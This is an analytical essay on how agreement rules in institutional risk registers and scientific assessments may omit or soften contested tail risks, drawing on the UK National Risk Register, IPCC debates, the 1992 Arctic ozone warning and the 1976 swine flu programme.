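# Consensus requirements and contested tail risks in institutional risk registers

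## Risk registers and the kinds of agreement they require

A risk register is a list of hazards that an institution maintains, usually with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a response for each. Companies, government departments, hospitals and managers of single building projects all keep them. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, defines a register as "a repository of risk information including the data understood about risks over ...". NIST, the US standards agency, repeats this definition in its guide *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025).

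Institutions compile risk registers through workshops, surveys and negotiations, and the participants do not always agree. Many institutions therefore list a hazard only when enough participants accept that it belongs there. An agreement rule, written or customary, sets how many are enough. The rule keeps out unfounded fears and personal preoccupations, but it may also keep out hazards that are very unlikely, very severe and disputed, because they may never gather enough support. People disagree about whether this happens regularly, and whether the agreement rule is to blame when it does.

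### Who keeps registers

Large companies and agencies seldom have just one register. NIST describes a hierarchy in which staff record the risks to individual systems, managers combine those records into registers for whole organisations, and senior leaders reduce these to a "risk profile". US rules define a risk profile as a ranked inventory of the most significant risks, and expressly not a complete one. A hazard can therefore appear on a low-level register but be left out at a higher level. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, recommend keeping a fuller "risk detail record" for each entry, since the register has room only for a summary.

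Governments keep registers of national emergencies. The UK government has a classified version, the National Security Risk Assessment, and a public one, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The July 2026 public edition has 95 entries (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios), according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register places them on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood bands against impact bands.

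Scientific assessment bodies do not keep spreadsheets of risks, but they do a similar job when they decide which hazards the evidence supports and how strongly. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the model to the UN committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) followed in 1988, and in 2025 the UN named the members of a scientific panel on AI. The radiation committee evaluates evidence and leaves standard-setting to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Findings from such bodies carry authority, but others must assign an owner and a budget for each risk.

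### What an entry contains and what it brings

In the UK government's guidance for project managers, a typical register entry has a code, the date, the name of whoever raised the risk, a description split into cause, event and impact, an owner, scores for likelihood and impact, a target rating, the planned responses, and the rating that will remain after those responses. A closed risk stays on the register, with a note of who closed it, when and why.

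The entry below condenses the Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather*, from the 2023 national risk register. Its likelihood, cost and owners come from *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Code and theme | 47, natural and environmental hazards |
| Cause | Solar flares, energetic particles and eruptions of material from the Sun |
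| Scenario | A storm about as large as the Carrington event of 1859, the biggest on record, lasting one to two weeks |
| Likelihood | 5–25% within five years |
| Impact | Regional power cuts, loss of satellite navigation and some telecommunications, disruption to aviation; about £9 billion in a 2022 estimate |
| Response needed | Mobile generators for a sustained period, resilient communications, help for emergency services and vulnerable people |
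| Recovery | Hours where safety systems have tripped, several months where transformers need replacing |
| Owners | Met Office for assessment; three departments for prevention and response, with the science department as coordinator |

Listing space weather on the register brought it an audit and a lead department. The audit was one of a series that the National Audit Office is conducting on listed risks. The Cabinet Office assigns each listed risk to one or more lead departments. For space weather, the energy department coordinated the work of the whole government with only half a full-time post. The science department took over in 2025 and had raised that to two posts by January 2026.

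Listing a risk gives a department an argument for money but does not automatically bring any. The government's 2021 strategy for space weather had no cost estimates or dedicated funds. In the 2025 Spending Review, the Cabinet Office asked departments for the first time which of their bids would improve resilience to listed risks, and it used the answers to advise the Treasury. Five packages relied heavily on space weather, and the science department told the auditors that all five had since won approval.

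Exercises and reporting have been patchy. Officials ran three discussion exercises in 2024, but nobody has yet run a full simulation with local responders. The steering group should meet every quarter, but the auditors found no evidence that it met between December 2024 and November 2025. Pandemic preparation has gone better, and the government has held its largest ever national pandemic exercise, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The UK government also has a central plan for each risk it rates catastrophic, which divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department.

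Solar particles can damage microelectronics, and since August 2023 two departments in turn have failed to find a policy team willing to assess that part of the space weather risk and plan for it. Listing a risk therefore does not guarantee protection, though not every omission is a disaster. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 edition, says that the register does not try to capture every risk. It aims for a representative set, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many hazards share, such as the loss of electricity. Omitting a hazard may matter little if its consequences are familiar, but this planning does not cover hazards whose consequences resemble nothing on the list.

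### Tail risks and contested risks

A tail risk is a hazard with a low probability and very severe consequences, named for the thin end of a probability curve. A contested risk is a hazard whose existence, probability or severity informed people disagree about. These are separate properties, though people often confuse them.

A national power failure in Britain is a tail risk that is not much contested. The UK government rates it as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact, and it is hard to argue that one cannot happen after a cascading voltage surge cut power across Spain and Portugal in 2025. The health risk of genetically modified crops was contested in the 1990s and 2000s but was not a tail risk, because the dispute was over whether eating them as part of an everyday diet was worse for health than eating conventional crops. Velasco and colleagues recount how decades of studies then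 converged on the finding that approved crops were no worse, so a risk can also stop being contested.

A risk is contested when informed people give it very different probabilities, such as one in a hundred and one in a million. A risk can be uncertain without being contested. Scientists may all accept that nobody knows how many computer chips a severe solar storm would upset, and a group can record that shared ignorance without dispute.

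Hazards with both properties cause the trouble, such as the claimed risk that advanced AI could escape human control with catastrophic results. Disagreements about these hazards persist because the events are rare. Flood records will eventually show that someone has badly misjudged the chance of a flood. If an event has never happened, two careful people can give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten thousand for decades without either being proved wrong, and a group that waits for them to agree may wait as long.

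### Kinds of agreement

Few registers specify what agreement an entry requires. To enter the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register*, a risk must threaten a substantial impact on the country's safety, security or critical systems. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular hazard meets that test, and institutions have several ways of settling such questions, some of them from fields far from risk management.

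Unanimity, the strictest kind of agreement, requires everyone to say yes. Its best-known use is in US federal criminal trials, where a jury can convict only if all its members agree. On a risk register, the same rule would give each participant a veto, and someone who was unsure about a hazard would block its entry as effectively as someone who was certain it was imaginary.

Consensus usually means general agreement with no sustained objection. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes a standard on risk management, defines it in roughly that way and adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. Doubters can let a text pass without endorsing it. Much then depends on the chair, who has to decide whether an objection counts as sustained.

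Other bodies can decide by vote. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, has a review committee that recommends which substances to list. Its members must first try for consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough. India objected to listing the insecticide endosulfan and could have blocked it under a unanimity rule, but the committee advanced it by vote and the treaty's parties listed it in 2011.

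Line-by-line negotiation affects a text's wording more than whether it is approved. The IPCC is the standard example. Scientists write the assessment, and government delegations then approve the summary for policymakers one line at a time.

A chair or an accountable office may also decide alone after consulting others. The British national register comes closest to this, with a department in the chair's place. The lead department scores each of its risks, and panels of outside and government experts, each under an independent chairperson, review the result. According to the Cabinet Office, these experts refine information, point out uncertainty and help to resolve inconsistent scores, but they have no veto. At the earlier stage of defining a scenario, guidance for officials published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) only encourages risk owners to work with experts. Such a system can list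 a hazard that most of the experts doubt, or omit one because a single department is unpersuaded.

The last kind is convergence in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy has long used such surveys to forecast technologies. Delphi organisers stop when answers stabilise or when a preset share of the panel, often around 70 or 75 per cent, gives the same answer. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on the views of over 1,300 experts who were not asked to agree.

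Agreement on everyday risk registers is mostly a matter of custom. In the Australian Department of Finance's *Element 7*, a set of guidance sheets for officials, a workshop produces a draft register, the organisers send it to participants for review, and the next step begins once "the risk register is agreed". The steps don't include a vote or a procedure for handling disagreement. Adding a risk to a project register can be easier. Under the UK government's guidance, anyone with a legitimate interest may raise a risk, and one risk manager verifies it and assigns an owner. But someone still has to take on the risk, and the microelectronics case suggests that repeated polite refusals from possible owners can act as an unwritten veto.

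### Four ways to lose a hazard

A missed hazard is a real hazard that the register leaves out. This can happen because nobody raises it, because the group rejects it, or because averaging brings its score below the cut-off for listing. The group can also list a hazard but weaken its wording, probability or severity until everyone can accept the entry. An agreement rule directly affects rejection, averaging and weakening, and it can also discourage people from raising hazards at all.

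Whether a hazard is refused a place on the register can depend on the rule for agreement. Suppose ten people consider a hazard and seven accept it. It would be listed under a two-thirds vote but not under a unanimity rule, even though the people and the evidence are the same. If only three accept it, it fails under either rule, and could be listed only if a single official made the decision and found the three convincing.

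Averaging can also remove a hazard from the register without anyone vetoing it. If the same ten people score the hazard's impact from 1 to 5, and three give it 5 while seven give it 1, the average is 2.2, and a register with a cut-off of 3 drops it. In the spreadsheet, 2.2 looks like a mild hazard on which everyone agreed, although three people expect a catastrophe and seven expect next to nothing. In the 2023 edition of its register, the British government averaged across hazards. It grouped its most sensitive risks by theme and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores, which protects secrets but also hides the score of the worst risk in each group.

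Softening is harder to catch because the list still looks complete. Reviewers may change a months-long national blackout to a regional disruption, and the hazard keeps its row in the table. Velasco and colleagues note that government involvement may shape what the IPCC's summaries emphasise or soften. Registers that use a reasonable worst-case scenario leave room for softening. This scenario is the single severe but plausible version of a hazard that a government plans for. The UK government excludes "highly unlikely extremes" from these scenarios to keep preparations proportionate. That is a sensible aim, but when a tail risk is contested, the dispute may be entirely about which extremes are highly unlikely, and the winning side decides which version everyone else prepares for.

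Some hazards go unraised because the person who has thought of them expects the committee to reject them. Someone who has watched a committee turn down two odd-sounding risks may well keep quiet about another to protect their credibility. Other hazards go unraised because nobody has thought of them, which is not the fault of any agreement rule. Officials who write guidance seem alert to the first problem. The UK government tells project managers to make people feel safe to raise risks, and its *Orange Book* calls for a culture that welcomes constructive challenge. The Australian Department of Finance reminds workshop organisers not to forget risks of high consequence and low likelihood. The same Australian guidance advises against spending too much time on any one risk and suggests holding long discussions elsewhere, which in practice is likely to mean discussions of disputed risks. This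 advice shows that officials worry about people staying silent, but not how often it happens. Refused hazards may appear in minutes, and softened ones in earlier drafts, but a hazard that somebody decided not to mention usually leaves no record.

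## The case that agreement rules drop contested hazards

Critics argue that agreement rules predictably drop severe, disputed hazards first. Most of these critics are climate scientists and historians of science, and they write about scientific assessments such as the IPCC's, not about risk registers. The argument below combines their claims.

1. A disputed hazard has fewer supporters than an undisputed one, by definition.
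2. An agreement rule therefore turns away disputed hazards first, however severe they are.
3. A participant who raises a false alarm pays more for the mistake than one who stays silent about a real danger, so people who are unsure tend to withhold their support.
4. Outsiders take a missing hazard, or a mild version of a severe one, as a sign that experts think the risk is low, so nobody corrects the omission.

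If all four premises hold, a register compiled under such a rule will miss too many severe, disputed hazards, and its users will not know. The first two premises are hard to deny, but they do not show that the rule makes a register worse, because most false alarms are disputed too. The critics also need to show that the rule excludes hazards the evidence would justify listing, and they rely mainly on the third premise to show this.

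### Why groups settle on the low end

A group can agree that a hazard exists but dispute its size. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* (Scientific American, 2019), an article by Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson about their book *Discerning Experts*, gives a hypothetical example. Most scientists think the answer to some question lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. The group reports 1 to 10 because everyone accepts that range and not everyone accepts 100. A risk register compiled this way would still list the hazard but would soften it by leaving out the highest estimate.

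How far the result is biased low depends on what the group is trying to agree on. If it reports only as much risk as every member will accept, the most sceptical member sets the figure, and the result is always low. If it reports the range where most opinions overlap, it drops outlying opinions at both ends, and the result is low only when the outliers are mostly high. That is true in the example and probably for many catastrophes, because the harm from a hazard cannot fall below zero but can be many times the usual estimate.

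Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson call the wish to speak with one voice "univocality", and they found several reasons for it. Some scientists fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing. Others think that even willing officials will struggle to act on a muddled message. Some people also assume that all reasonable people agree about facts, so a divided report looks to them like mere opinion. An assessment has a deadline and rewards agreement, whereas in ordinary academic work scientists have no deadline for agreeing and can win attention by contradicting a famous colleague.

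The desire for consensus can affect an assessment before anyone counts how many members support a claim. Scientists who treat consensus as a requirement may avoid awkward subjects or leave out experts with a reputation for controversy. A committee chosen this way could agree unanimously without any member hiding their views.

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC had already established the general credibility of climate science, so governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than further consensus. It said policymakers had to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus might exclude or play down. In an interview with Peck (*Climate scientist questions consensus process*, 2007), Oppenheimer said the parts people disagree about may be the most important, because the biggest changes could lie there. Solomon, Alley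 and other IPCC authors objected in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several statements in *The Limits of Consensus* misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the panel to understate the risk of a large rise in sea level.

### Unequal blame

The third premise is that people are held to account sooner for false alarms than for missed warnings. The climate scientist James Hansen, then at NASA, gave a well-known version of this argument in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). He thought that scientists worry more about "crying wolf" than about "fiddling while Rome burns" because the first danger is more immediate. A false alarm can damage a reputation within months, while someone who fails to warn of a disaster decades away may never have to answer for it. Hansen compared this to the human preference for immediate rewards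 over delayed ones, and suggested that it could make even rational scientists irrationally reticent.

Hansen's evidence for this is mostly personal. In a lawsuit over California's car emissions rules, a lawyer for the carmakers asked Hansen to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not name one on the spot, despite having sensed deep concern among the relevant scientists in private. Hansen also describes a "John Mercer effect", after the glaciologist who warned in 1978 that warming could break up the West Antarctic ice sheet. People treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and Hansen believed that cautious scientists also did better at winning grants. The US Department of Energy had withdrawn a promise to fund Hansen's group after a 1981 paper on the effects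 of burning fossil fuels.

Hansen admitted that he could not prove reticence existed, and one participant's stories about a dispute are weak evidence. But one of his stories includes testimony from the other side. In 1989, scientists at a conference told a reporter from *Science* that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming was probably under way. They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. If they were right about their colleagues, an agreement rule that relied on a show of hands at that meeting would have undercounted the claim's supporters.

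Physicists may face similar pressure. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the claim that particle colliders could destroy the Earth, suggests that physicists who spoke out about such dangers could lose standing among colleagues. The physicist Francesco Calogero, who criticised the risk assessment for an American collider, thanked several colleagues without naming them, apparently to avoid associating them with the view that the collider might be dangerous. This pressure is a conjecture supported by a single acknowledgement.

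But the same study describes a medical researcher who feared professional ruin for publicly doubting some diagnoses of Lyme disease. Perhaps people are punished for departing from whatever their field already believes, whether they raise an alarm or doubt one. If so, the third premise would work in reverse among specialists who are already alarmed, and the register would collect false entries.

### Erring on the side of least drama

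Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues suggest in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists demand stronger evidence for a surprising or alarming conclusion than for a dull one, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". They based this hypothesis on comparisons of past climate projections with later observations, and on interviews between 2008 and 2011 with scientists who had studied or assessed the ozone layer and the Antarctic ice.

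They think the main cause is the values of science. Scientists admire restraint and dispassion, and a forecast of drowned cities provokes an emotional response that many of them feel is out of place in their work. Researchers also depend on their reputations, so they have reason to avoid anything that might make colleagues distrust them. The authors suspect that women may be judged more harshly for sounding alarmed, because people are quicker to dismiss them as emotional, but leave this as a question for research.

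The usual 95 per cent threshold in statistics also guards more strictly against declaring an effect that does not exist than against missing a real one. On a risk register, the same habit would mean tolerating missed hazards to avoid false entries.

Outside pressure adds to this. When NASA warned in 1992 of an Arctic ozone hole that did not then appear, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. They do not think that accusations of exaggeration explain everything, because the IPCC draws on scientists from all over the world and the pattern seems to be older than the worst of the attacks. They also point to the 1980s debate over whether a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, which had no industry or politics behind it. Many geologists resisted the idea, and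 the palaeontologist Dale Russell described colleagues as preferring whichever hypothesis satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

Brysse and colleagues suggest that the tendency to avoid dramatic outcomes may be stronger when scientists meet to write an assessment than when they work alone. Earlier writers had noticed that consensus processes tend to obscure extreme outcomes of every kind. Brysse and colleagues add that the process "is not symmetric" and avoids dramatic outcomes in particular. They base the claim about groups mainly on one decision, the IPCC's treatment of Antarctic ice in its 2007 report, and call for more research.

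In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) accepts that the IPCC has made missteps, but thinks the examples show a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning rather than a fear of drama. He adds that plenty of scientists make dramatic predictions, and that he and other critics of a forecast that Arctic sea ice would soon vanish objected because it had no physical basis. If Schmidt is right, a contested hazard may be left out of a register because nobody can attach a defensible number to it, and a looser agreement rule would not bring it back.

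Stefan Rahmstorf, another climate scientist, replied in a comment under Schmidt's post that the dramatic forecasters are exceptions. He said that most scientists are safer in the moderate mainstream, and that writing by consensus plausibly pulls a text towards the lowest common denominator. Neither scientist offered a way to tell the two explanations apart, and both could apply to the same report.

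### How outsiders read an omission

Omissions do more harm when readers misunderstand them, and Oppenheimer and colleagues argue that readers usually do, because published numbers become anchored in policymakers' minds. The full IPCC chapters describe the limits of the models, but Oppenheimer and colleagues complain, in a passage reprinted in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, that these caveats are "often cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries that officials read. Hansen gives the example of the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise, which expressly left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow. Many news reports nevertheless described it as a reduced forecast.

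A risk register makes this misreading easier, since a short table has even less room for caveats than a summary for policymakers. A reader cannot tell whether a hazard is absent because everyone thought it negligible or because the group was evenly divided, and only the first reason is reassuring. Even when a register includes a statement that it is incomplete, as the British one does, readers still have to guess which reason applies.

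*Scientific consensus-seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, reports a different objection from some political philosophers, who think consensus masks legitimate disagreement among scientists. That objection would hold even if a panel overstated dangers as often as it understated them. The argument about contested hazards depends on the more specific claim that consensus makes panels understate dangers more often than they overstate them.

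### What the argument needs in order to hold

The argument that agreement rules drop contested hazards needs a consistent bias towards understatement, which would show up as many more underestimates than overestimates when someone checks old assessments against events. A cautious panel may give wide ranges, refuse to give a figure, or stay close to what its members already believe, but none of these habits produces that bias. The economist Ross Garnaut, who reviewed climate policy in Australia, thought scientists were reluctant to stray far from the average view in their field. Brysse and colleagues answer that this would scatter estimates on both sides of the average. They make a similar point about the fear of being wrong, since a person can be wrong in either direction.

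The case also depends on the agreement rule itself having an effect. Much of the evidence for reticence involves no such rule. Nobody had to approve Mercer's paper by consensus, and the geologists who opposed the meteorite hypothesis were giving their own opinions in journals. If scientists are cautious with or without an agreement rule, an institution that abolished its rule and let one official decide after consulting the same scientists could end up with much the same list of risks.

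The best evidence on this point in the climate literature, Patt (1997), predates the least-drama hypothesis. *Assessing Extreme Outcomes* examined 38 climate reports published between 1981 and 1997 and recorded whether each one discussed a sudden collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which a minority of scientists then thought possible within a century. Of the 14 reports written by volunteer panels with varied interests seeking agreement, nine never mentioned the collapse. Of the 17 written by paid staff or consultants to advise a particular client, five left it out, as did two of the seven written by advocates. The gap between agreement and advisory reports remained after Patt allowed for each report's date and length.

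Patt's explanation rests on a panel's need to agree, not on timid scientists. Individual researchers were publishing on the ice sheet in leading journals, and some had built careers on it. A panel, however, could not easily agree on how to present the risk. Some members would insist on treating it as a major threat, while others would say that any serious discussion gave the idea a legitimacy it did not deserve. Panels also had reason to fear that one controversial topic would damage the credibility of the whole report. Both problems could arise even among people who were individually willing to discuss catastrophe.

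The comparison has weaknesses. Patt alone classified the reports by type, and clients had commissioned some of the advisory reports specifically to study rising seas. Five of the 17 advisory reports have "sea level" in their titles, and all five discuss the collapse in detail. Without those five and the two agreement reports with "sea level" in their titles, seven of the 12 remaining advisory reports mention the collapse, compared with four of the 12 remaining agreement reports. With so few reports, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

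Besides having to agree, the agreement panels differed from the advisers in being unpaid and writing for a much wider readership. Isolating the effect of the agreement rule would require giving similar groups the same evidence and varying only the number of people who must agree.

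## The case for requiring agreement

If anyone could add a hazard to a register alone, the register would fill up with individual mistakes and pet causes. An agreement rule keeps many of these out, because one person's error is unlikely to convince several colleagues. Its defenders can also argue that the people who pay for precautions will trust an agreed list, that a department will manage a risk it has agreed to list, and that a short list is easier to act on. Any rule strict enough to reduce false entries will also exclude more real hazards, so defenders have to show that false entries do serious harm. The best evidence for this comes from public false alarms.

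### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields the ground from ultraviolet light, and chlorine from industrial chemicals called CFCs destroys that ozone. Over Antarctica, chlorine turns into reactive forms on cloud particles that appear only in extreme cold, and it attacks the ozone when sunlight returns in spring. British scientists announced the resulting hole in 1985. The Arctic usually warms too early for chlorine to destroy as much ozone there.

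In January 1992, instruments on a converted spy plane over New England and eastern Canada measured 1.5 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide, a compound that destroys ozone. This was about 50 per cent more than anyone had found over Antarctica, according to a Washington Post report in the Roanoke Times (1992). The team also found unusually little of the nitrogen oxides that normally limit the damage chlorine does. The scientists were so alarmed that they announced their findings on 3 February, before completing their analysis in late March. They said that parts of the Northern Hemisphere could lose 30 to 40 per cent of their ozone if weather conditions allowed.

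The Arctic stratosphere had already warmed in late January, and chlorine monoxide then declined, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later explained in *Ozone Destroying Chlorine Exist Longer This Year Than Last* (1993). Without the cold, the cloud particles could not form, and no hole appeared that spring. A panel that insisted on a finished analysis would have avoided the mistake. But if the cold had lasted, the panel's warning would have come too late, because the worst losses would have been in February and March.

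Brysse and colleagues recount that an editorial in the conservative Washington Times accused people at NASA of wanting to create a panic for ideological reasons, and expressed the hope that fewer people would listen next time. *The Hole Story* (1992), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, suggested that NASA had timed the news to support a budget request. Some scientists were critical too, including one at NASA who told the magazine that the agency "really jumped the gun". A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

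The political costs are harder to trace. *NASA and the Environment*, a history published by NASA (2023), describes the episode as an embarrassment. It also says the Washington Times attacked the agency's science as "political" for years, which damaged NASA's relations with politicians. In 1995 the chairman of the House science committee threatened a major cut to NASA's environmental research, and another Republican introduced a bill to delay the CFC ban from 1996 to 2000. But the history attributes these moves mainly to a new Republican majority hostile to environmental regulation. The bill failed, and the attempts to cut the research mostly failed too.

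The warning also had benefits. The Senate responded by voting 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out of CFCs, and President George H. W. Bush brought the deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995. The hazard was also real. In January 1995 some regions above Siberia lost 25 per cent of their ozone, and for a few days as much as 40 per cent, according to Discover's *North Hole*. In the winter of 2010–11, after an unusually long cold spell, Arctic ozone fell to its lowest level on record, and NASA compared the hole to those of some Antarctic years. The scientists of 1992 got the timing wrong, but a register that listed severe Arctic ozone loss as a possibility would have been correct.

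### Credibility and what it is for

Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientific assessments follow a "crying wolf principle". If assessors raise the alarm too often, people will ignore them when the danger is real. Ministers, finance officials and boards must keep taking a risk register seriously. The British Treasury, for instance, would have little reason to give listed risks weight in its spending decisions if the register included every fear anyone had raised.

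Brysse and colleagues reply by asking what credibility is worth if nobody uses it to warn people about real hazards. This does not fully answer Shanklin, who could say that keeping quiet about a doubtful hazard now will make a better-founded warning more credible later. But that defence works only if the institution eventually issues such a warning, and an agreement rule strict enough to exclude every disputed catastrophe would prevent that.

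A false register entry probably also does less harm than the ozone affair suggests. NASA's scientists called a press conference and warned of ozone loss in the coming spring. Few newspapers would attack an agency for listing Arctic ozone loss in a table with a low probability. A false entry wastes some staff time and money, and enough of them could discredit a register, but a single one is unlikely to.

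### The swine flu programme of 1976

Requiring agreement does not always keep alarming hazards off the agenda. In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, and one of them died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in the man who died and three others. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the health secretary commissioned in 1977, is the fullest account of what followed.

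The CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 10 March. In *Sencer Decides*, their chapter on this meeting, Neustadt and Fineberg report that most members put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent but did not share their figures. Few expected the virus to be as severe as in 1918, though nobody could rule it out. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered. David Sencer, the CDC's director, chaired the meeting and did not pursue the question. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to administer it. Sencer then recommended immunising the whole population.

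President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from the scientists himself. His staff invited Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the creators of rival polio vaccines, partly because agreement between such determined opponents would be reassuring. Alexander was not on the list. The chapter *Ford Announces* describes the meeting on 24 March. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and every hand went up. He asked for objections and got a long silence, then offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office. One expert later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was certain. Ford remembered thinking, "If you've got unanimity, you'd better go with it". He announced the same day that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Meanwhile, people inside the CDC were telling a CBS journalist, on condition of anonymity, that the plan was unjustified.

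Vaccination began on 1 October. Officials suspended it on 16 December, after doctors reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. By then more than 40 million civilians had been vaccinated, and there was no pandemic. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reported 1,098 cases of the syndrome across the country between October and January, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people, and estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million. At these rates, 40 million vaccinations would cause nearly 400 extra cases and about 20 deaths.

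Here a unanimous group put a tail risk at the top of the national agenda, which counts against the claim that agreement rules favour omission. That claim depends partly on people being blamed more for false alarms than for missed warnings. CDC staff worried that people would accuse them of crying wolf. But a senior colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, and that blame could have arrived within a year. Blame for ignoring sea-level rise, Hansen's example, would come much later, if at all. Agreement rules may therefore favour raising the alarm when a disaster would come soon and have an obvious culprit, and favour omission when it would come late. This explanation fits both cases, but one episode cannot establish it.

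The swine flu affair also casts doubt on the claim that agreement filters out error and advocacy. Neustadt and Fineberg found that several people had their own reasons for wanting mass vaccination. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wanted to promote his theories about flu cycles, Salk hoped to fill gaps in the population's immunity, and a public health dean wanted to advance his neglected field, epidemiology. A committee screens out one member's agenda only if the other members do not share it. In *Reflections*, their closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg warn that panels whose members have long known one another tend towards "group think" and overselling.

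Neustadt and Fineberg also point out that agreement on a general conclusion can hide disagreement about the details. One expert may expect a mild pandemic while another thinks a pandemic unlikely but potentially severe, and both can vote for vaccination without discovering the difference. Two people could likewise accept the same entry on a risk register while imagining quite different hazards. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to give probabilities, because people who assign different numbers have to explain why. The flu specialists disliked giving probabilities and thought it unprofessional to do so in front of laymen.

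Defenders of agreement rules can reply that Ford's show of hands was a poor way to find agreement, because nobody had invited the best-known doubter and the experts had to object in front of the President. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that the main finding of an anonymous Delphi study that autumn was that vaccination would be most cost-effective if limited to people over 25. This is a fair defence of well-designed agreement procedures, but many risk workshops are more like Ford's meeting than an anonymous survey.

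The main mistake in 1976 was also in the response, since pandemic flu belonged on any list of national hazards. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government should have made the vaccine and held it until something like a second outbreak justified using it, but Sencer had combined manufacture and vaccination in one decision. Sencer and Millar, who ran the programme, still believed 30 years later that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. They noted that if the virus had spread, the vaccine's protection would have far outweighed its small risk.

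The programme damaged the CDC's reputation. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, which had given Sencer "terrific clout". In 1978 Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that for some years people would accuse the agency of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine, but they did not measure the effect. The unanimous vote did little to protect the agency, since its internal doubts were on the evening news the same day. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release some of the remaining vaccine, and he held the expert discussion in public, with television cameras in the room. The Washington Post praised the openness. An institution worried about its credibility may do better to show its disagreements than to resolve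 them in private.

### Finding an owner

An agreement rule can also win the support of the people who must act on the register. Officials who have argued over an entry and accepted it will find it harder to disown later. Velasco and colleagues make a similar argument for the IPCC, whose line-by-line approval gives its summaries political support from all 195 participating governments. The panel's assessments became the scientific basis for the Paris Agreement. But the process also slows the panel down and brings political negotiation into its scientific summaries.

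The swine flu programme shows what happens when experts agree but the people doing the work do not. Manufacturers and their insurers would not release the vaccine until Congress protected them from lawsuits. Private doctors gave only 15 per cent of the injections. Some small states vaccinated 80 per cent of their adults, while others vaccinated no more than 10 per cent. Neustadt and Fineberg suspected that local officials who believed in the threat did far more than those who did not, but they admitted their evidence was thin and called for a proper study.

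If they were right, the owner's belief in a risk matters most. This is a reason for consulting the likely owner carefully, but not for giving everyone in the workshop a veto. Requiring even the owner's consent before listing a hazard is risky, because a department may refuse it to avoid the work. The solar threat to microelectronics shows how long a risk can go without a willing owner. If the register lists a hazard with no owner, a minister can at least see the gap and assign someone to fill it.

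### Keeping the list short

A body that lists every risk gives decision-makers no guidance on priority. The British register already has more entries than any minister could follow closely, and many more hazards are conceivable. Each entry also takes up the time of people with other duties. In 1976, some CDC staff feared that preparing for swine flu would interrupt their work on other diseases. Neustadt and Fineberg later argued that federal spending on flu vaccine should have to compete with other health programmes. When a register admits everything, supporters of a new entry face no such competition, because they do not have to show that it matters more than anything else on the list.

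An institution can set priorities by ranking a long list of risks, as US agencies do with their risk profiles, without leaving anything off the full register. Requiring agreement is a crude way to shorten the list because it removes disputed risks, however important, and keeps any that nobody bothers to challenge. A hospital could end up listing a leaking car-park roof, which everyone accepts, and omitting the collapse of its only supplier of a vital drug because half the committee considers that far-fetched.

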